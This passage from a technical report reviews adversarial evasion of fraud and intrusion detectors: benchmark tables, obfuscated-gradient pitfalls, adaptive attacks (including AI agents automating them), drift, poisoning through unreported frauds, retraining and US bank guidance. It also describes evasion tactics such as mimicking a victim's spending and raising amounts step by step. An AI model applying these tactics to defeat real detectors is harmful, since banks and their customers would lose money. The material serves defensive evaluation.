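*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models on five datasets. It altered only inputs from the class that the detector should catch, such as botnet flows or risky loans, and counted an invalid record as a failed attack. Its attack is therefore stronger than the one in FraudBench, which adds boosted trees, PR-AUC and the comparison of validity rules. The next table gives the share of risky Lending Club loans that each network flagged, with and without adversarial training on PGD examples.

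| Network | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% | 101% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% | 92% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% | 12% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −1% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% | −324% |

The first row agrees closely with FraudBench's 104% on the same kind of loans. But the same defence on the same data restored almost nothing for VIME, and it ruined two other networks, TabNet and STG. TabNet stopped flagging any loans, yet its overall accuracy rose from 65.6% to 79.9% because about 80% of borrowers repay. STG had resisted the attack fairly well before the training. A bank therefore cannot assume that a recovery share measured on another model will apply to its own.

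### How weak tests flatter a defence

Some defences appear to work because they hide the gradient from the attack. Suppose a bank rounds each payment to the nearest €100 before scoring it, so that €480 counts as €500. A tiny change in the amount then has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not change the payment. But a fraudster who spends €440 gets the score of a €400 payment. The tester can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then check the result on the real detector.

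Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine image defences from one leading conference and found that seven owed their apparent strength to hidden gradients. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the defences converts each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy in its developers' test but only 30% against the new attack, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The developers had trained their model on a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

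Random defences hide the gradient in another way, and the tester can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many random draws, as with GAMER's masks. One such defence randomly switches off parts of the network, and its developers had tested it with a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged over ten draws at each step of their attack and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

Reusing inputs made for another model can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In the clearest case, the recovery share of Novo and Morla's retrained detector fell from 103% to 5% once they attacked it directly. Alatawi's tests with transferred attacks have the same weakness, because they do not measure resistance to an attacker who studies the defended detector.

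Athalye and colleagues list five signs that the attack, not the attacker's prospects, is at fault:

- A one-step attack does more damage than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model does more damage than one with full access.
- Even an unlimited budget does not bring success to 100%.
- Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails.
- A larger budget does not increase success.

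The last sign appeared when Fok and colleagues attacked their card-fraud detector. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can be weak even if none of the five signs appears, particularly if it adds random noise.

A single gradient-free attack may not be enough to test boosted trees. On the small card dataset, boosted trees had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the detector's yes-or-no outputs. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes, because it normally searches for the smallest change that works instead of staying within a fixed budget. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) advises researchers to report when an attack cannot run on a detector and not to count this as robustness.

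### Designing an attack against the defence

By 2020 most developers of image defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, but often poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had passed such a test, and got around every one. A common fault was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

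Their own attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They read each paper and its code, looked for the component the defence depended on, and targeted it. Where possible, they attacked the whole system at once, including any step that processes the input before it reaches the model. For defences that detect altered inputs, they often picked an ordinary input and changed the malicious one until the network's internal response to both was nearly the same, leaving little for a filter that relies on that response to detect.

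None of the traffic filters with published test details has faced an attack like this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that resisting an attacker unaware of the defence is a bare minimum and in no way suggests that the defence will survive further attacks.

A tester should also count how many inputs get past the detector under at least one of the attacks tested. Suppose one attack gets frauds 1 to 40 out of 100 past a detector and another gets frauds 31 to 60 past it. Their success rates are 40% and 30%, but a fraudster who can use either one succeeds with 60 of the 100.

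AI agents are starting to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues concluded nobody could do because each attack has to fit its defence. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in researchers' own code. Agents have become far better at programming since then, so a bank without specialists can probably now use one to make a useful first attempt at an attack. If the agent fails, that doesn't show that the defence is sound.

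### The cost on ordinary data

A defended detector needs a second test on unaltered data, with the threshold it will use in practice, because a recovery share does not measure false alarms. In the phishing data in *TabularBench*, half of the web addresses are phishing and half are legitimate, so each network's published precision and recall are enough to calculate how many legitimate addresses it flags.

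| Network | Recovery share | Legitimate addresses flagged, undefended | Legitimate addresses flagged, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 98% | 5% | 59% |
| STG | 91% | 9% | 22% |
| TabTransformer | 56% | 6% | 8% |
| RLN | 54% | 6% | 9% |
| VIME | 47% | 7% | 8% |

The two networks that recovered the largest share of their lost detection also had the largest increases in false alarms. TabNet caught 91.8% of phishing addresses under attack, but largely because it now flagged most addresses, including legitimate ones. The other three networks recovered about half of their lost detection, with one to three extra false alarms per hundred legitimate addresses. That result is more useful, but the false-alarm rate is still far too high for a payment system. A bank comparing two defences should set both to the same false-positive rate on clean data before comparing their recall under attack.

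### A checklist for reading a claimed recovery

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that a useless defence could satisfy every item on its checklist. The same is true of the checklist here, which is more useful for exposing doubtful claims than for confirming good ones.

- **Score.** Look for recall or PR-AUC on malicious inputs. Accuracy can rise while detection falls to zero.
- **Size of the loss.** Ignore the recovery share if the attack did less damage than the usual variation between training runs.
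- **Validity.** Check that the attack repaired its records as it went. A low success rate after filtering proves little.
- **Attacker's options.** Check that the attack could change everything a real attacker can, including categories such as card type, and nothing else.
- **Target.** The researchers should have run the attack afresh on the defended detector, with any filter included.
- **Effort.** Look for at least one attack without gradients, and for evidence that more steps would not have changed the result.
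- **Randomness.** For a random defence, the attack should average over many draws.
- **Budget.** Success should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%, unless the defence comes with a proof that it cannot.
- **Time.** The test data should be later than the training data, and the researchers should have fixed the threshold beforehand.
- **Clean cost.** Find the defended detector's recall and false-positive rate without an attack, and work out the daily false alarms at the real rate of fraud or intrusion.
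- **Simple alternative.** Compare the defence with a detector that ignores the features an attacker can change.

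## Keeping a defended detector working

A detector that passes every test before launch can still fail a few months later, because customers change how they spend, networks carry new services, and attackers adapt to whatever stopped them. The defender has to keep updating the detector, often before knowing which recent payments or flows were malicious.

### What changes after deployment

A bank usually learns that its detector missed a fraud only when the customer complains, which can take weeks, so the detector's recent results look better than they are. Suppose a detector catches 80 of a week's 100 frauds, and customers have so far reported five of the 20 it missed. The bank knows of 85 frauds and calculates a recall of 94%, when the true figure is 80%.

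Meanwhile, the data change over time, which researchers call *concept drift*. In *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, Uddin (2026) tested detectors on payments made after those in their training data. The area under the ROC curve fell by 0.063 (from 0.921 to 0.858) for an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences, but by only 0.002 for XGBoost.

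Drift also makes a fraudster's work harder. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a bank that keeps retraining may change its detector while a fraudster is still studying it. Features computed from a card's history also make the detector harder to study, because the same purchase can pass on one stolen card and fail on another. A fraudster with unlimited cards could use each one once and finish before the detector changed. How many cards a realistic attack needs is an open question.

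In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) tested common attacks on card-fraud detection and found that they performed poorly because their designers had assumed attackers with more knowledge and control than they have in card fraud. But Lunghi also presents FRAUD-RLA, an attack built for card fraud that learns by trial and error, as evidence that better-suited attacks are possible.

### Do real attackers do this?

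elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that most published attacks would not work on a real network. An outsider can alter only the packets, which may break the intrusion, rarely knows which features the detector uses, and never sees its output, since alerts go to the security team.

ElShehaby and Matrawy find three ways intruders might evade a detector, each with a drawback. Intruders can pad packets with random bytes, which requires no knowledge of the detector but sometimes makes the intrusion easier to detect. They can infer the detector's reactions from response times and processor use, but these also vary with ordinary network load. Or they can train a substitute detector, but in the example the paper examines, the attacker was assumed to have half of the target's training data.

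They also cite *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry. They say the paper identified no real attacker who had used gradients and concluded that attackers rely on simpler methods that work.

The payment cases support that conclusion. Fraudsters bought aged accounts to look established, and operators of fake Taobao accounts ran scripts that browsed before buying. Both are forms of evasion that need no gradient, so a defender should test simple, obvious changes before running FGSM or PGD.

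The argument that evasion attacks are impractical is also weaker for payments than for networks, because a fraudster at least learns whether a payment went through. Where the argument depends on the effort an attack takes, it is becoming weaker as AI agents do more of the programming.

### A detector retrained every day

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether routine retraining disrupts an attack. They trained three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then retrained them daily on a random sample of old and new traffic that contained no altered flows. The attacker had full knowledge of the first day's detector and used its gradients on all three days. The table gives recall under PGD.

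| Detector | No attack | Attacked the same day | One day later | Two days later | Recovery share after one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% | 79% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 61% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Recall understates the damage to the convolutional network because it leaves out false alarms, and the researchers altered ordinary traffic as well as attacks. Their precision figures imply that the network flagged about 75% of ordinary flows on the first day, 11% on the second and 4% on the third.

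These recovery shares apply only to an attacker whose information is a day or two old. The researchers did not attack the retrained detectors with fresh gradients, and nothing in the retraining would make such an attack harder. They also say that retraining probably does nothing against random padding, the evasion method they consider most practical.

The support vector machine's complete recovery is suspicious. Its boundary is linear, so the previous day's attack would become harmless only if one update rotated that boundary by nearly a right angle. The dataset contains different intrusions on different days, so each update may have changed the detectors far more than a normal day's traffic would.

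### When missed fraud enters the training data

If a fraud gets through and nobody reports it, the bank stores it as a legitimate payment, and a detector retrained on that data learns from the wrong label. The evasion attack then also poisons the training data, even though the fraudster never alters it directly. Lunghi and colleagues generally consider poisoning impractical in payments, but they note that detectors that give recent data extra weight are easier to influence.

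A missed fraud also distorts the customer's history, even if the bank never retrains the detector. Suppose a simple detector flags any transfer above 1.5 times a customer's average, and the customer has made four transfers of €200. A fraudster can send €300 without being flagged. That raises the average to €220 and the limit to €330, and a transfer of €330 then raises the limit to €357.

Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated a two-month attack of this kind in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, a 2023 study from the Politecnico di Milano. They used about 471,000 legitimate transfers from an Italian bank and added frauds, most of them synthetic. The attacker has malware on the devices of 30 customers, watches their spending and imitates it. Before sending a transfer, the attacker tests it on a substitute detector and lowers the amount until the transfer passes. If the bank's detector also passes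 it, the attacker tries for more money next time. If the bank's detector flags it, the bank protects that customer from then on.

Their defence creates similar frauds in advance:

1. Pick random legitimate transfers.
2. Keep the amount and time, which a fraudster can imitate, but change details such as the recipient's account and the internet connection.
3. Recompute the features and keep the transfers that the current detector misses.
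4. Put them in the training data in place of the originals, labelled as fraud, and retrain.

The next table gives the average amount an attacker steals when they know nothing about the bank's detector, except in the last column, where they know everything about the detector and the defence.

| Detector | Stolen, no defence | Stolen, with defence | Reduction | Reduction, fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
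| XGBoost | €186,700 | €1,300 | 99% | 76% |
| Random forest | €54,700 | €3,800 | 93% | 70% |
| Support vector machine | €290,800 | €25,000 | 91% | 73% |
| Logistic regression | €256,500 | €63,000 | 75% | 56% |
| Neural network | €266,800 | €113,900 | 57% | 35% |
| Random forest with autoencoder | €52,800 | €49,500 | 6% | 24% |

The defence worked mainly by stopping the first fraud against each customer. Against the fully informed attacker, it stopped almost no transfers but forced the attacker to steal less. Ordinary adversarial training of the neural network with FGSM let the uninformed attacker steal 13% more. Filters that look for unusual transfers gave no consistent benefit, since these frauds are designed to look normal.

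The defence raised false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. The undefended detectors already flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate transfers, at least 40 times the rate that the Fraud Detection Handbook considers too high. Even the smallest increase would add nearly 600 false alarms per 100,000 transfers. If a bank adjusted the threshold to keep false alarms manageable, the attacker would presumably steal more, and the published results do not show how much of that theft the defence would prevent.

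It is also unclear how much of the damage came from poisoning. When the attacker lacked full knowledge, only about 55 to 115 missed frauds entered a dataset of 476,000 transfers, and retraining weekly instead of fortnightly made no substantial difference. Every detector in the experiments was retrained, so there was no unretrained detector for comparison. The attacker's profits may have grown more because of distorted customer histories and a strategy of trying to take more money each time than because of a corrupted model.

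### Changed networks and altered traffic

A detector that resists evasion does not necessarily resist drift. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) tested XGBoost and RoBERTa against both. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, read each flow's features as text. The evasion attack moved the features of malicious flows part of the way towards the average for ordinary traffic.

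| Test | XGBoost, recall | XGBoost, false-positive rate | RoBERTa, recall | RoBERTa, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network (UNSW-NB15) | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Moved to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 87.1% | 27.5% | 87.1% | 77.6% |
| Trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, moved to UNSW-NB15 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Flows moved 20% of the way | 45.1% | 0.6% | 94.5% | 0.8% |
| Flows moved 50% of the way | 63.2% | 0.6% | 90.3% | 0.8% |

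RoBERTa was much more robust than XGBoost to the altered flows, but XGBoost did better after one of the two changes of network. Neither model was usable on a network it had not been trained on. XGBoost also processed about 5,800 times as many flows per second.

Both of these leads are less certain than they look. Atif and Ali chose their 29 features because XGBoost transferred well with them, which favours XGBoost in the test it won. With 36 features, XGBoost's F1 on the second network was 0.05 instead of 0.81, although its F1 on the original network was 0.997 with either set.

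RoBERTa's resistance may partly come from the way the attack works. At full strength, the attack gives every malicious flow the average values of ordinary traffic, and RoBERTa still flagged the result. It may have been reacting to combinations of values that averaging produces but that don't occur in real traffic. The attack also changed features that an intruder does not control, and the researchers trained RoBERTa only once per network.

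The third row is the most worrying for an operator because a detector that misses 96% of intrusions and raises few alarms appears to be working well. An operator would notice within the hour if a detector suddenly flagged three quarters of ordinary traffic.

### Monitoring and retraining

A defender should investigate a fall in alarms as seriously as a rise. They can check the number of alarms, the spread of scores and the values of the main features every day without waiting for labels. They should calculate recall and PR-AUC only for periods old enough for most complaints to have arrived. Uddin's framework tracks performance monthly and sets triggers for retraining. A sensible trigger is a drop in performance larger than the usual variation between training runs, but the defender should update the detector sooner if investigators confirm a new kind of evasion.

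Training on the newest data helps a detector keep up with drift but makes it more vulnerable to poisoning. Paladini and colleagues gave a six-month-old transfer 37% of the weight of a new one, which helps with drift but gives a recent missed fraud more influence. One compromise is to add confirmed frauds to the training data immediately and hold back apparently legitimate payments until customers have had time to complain.

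Before a retrained detector replaces the old one, the defender should:

- Keep earlier altered examples in the training data, since Novo and Morla's detectors became vulnerable to old attacks without them.
- Compare the old and new detectors on the same recent period, at the same false-positive rate.
- Attack the new detector afresh.
- Keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

Human reviewers also need to see some payments that the detector passed, or they can't correct the frauds it missed. A purely random sample would find few of these. In the earlier example of 100,000 payments, the working detector missed 40 frauds among the 99,600 payments it passed, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.4 frauds on average. Reviewers will find more by concentrating on payments just below the threshold, large transfers to new recipients and groups of near-identical attempts, with a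 small random sample to catch frauds that fit none of these patterns.

### Pricing a false alarm

To choose a threshold, a bank has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to stop one more fraud. Paladini and colleagues calculate

cost = false alarms + k × missed frauds

and set k to the number of legitimate transfers per fraud, about 97 in their data. That choice explains why their detectors raise so many alarms. If a false alarm costs €10 in staff time and customer annoyance, k = 97 values every missed fraud at €970, whatever the amount.

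Using the amount at stake is more accurate. If a is the loss from a missed fraud, c the cost of a false alarm and p the probability of fraud, flagging a payment is worthwhile when

p · a > (1 − p) · c, or p > c / (a + c)

With c at €10, the bank should flag a €480 payment if the probability of fraud is above 2%, but a €40 payment only if it is above 20%. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and an evasion attack lowers them. If there are more alarms than investigators can handle, investigators should start with the payments that have the largest expected loss, p · a. The bank should also include in a the losses from future frauds that a successful fraud may encourage.

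### What US bank supervisors expect

US bank regulators set out their expectations for such detectors in guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced the guidance in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

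The new guidance does not require banks to run evasion tests. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", in a statement quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Supervisors can still act when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, according to KPMG (2026).

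The guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It therefore covers a fraud detector made of boosted trees but apparently not one built on a generative language model.

The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, has a separate framework to help examiners assess what it calls "Super Intelligence", including its use in fraud detection. The framework has sections on testing, cybersecurity and performance monitoring. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that it does not create new expectations for banks.

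Uddin's framework, published in May 2026, is meant to help banks satisfy several regulators at once. Its outline includes checks for drift, fairness and stable explanations, but no test against altered payments, so a bank could complete every check without learning whether a fraudster can get past its detector by delaying a payment until noon. The framework also relies on the 2011 guidance, which Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists among the documents withdrawn in April.
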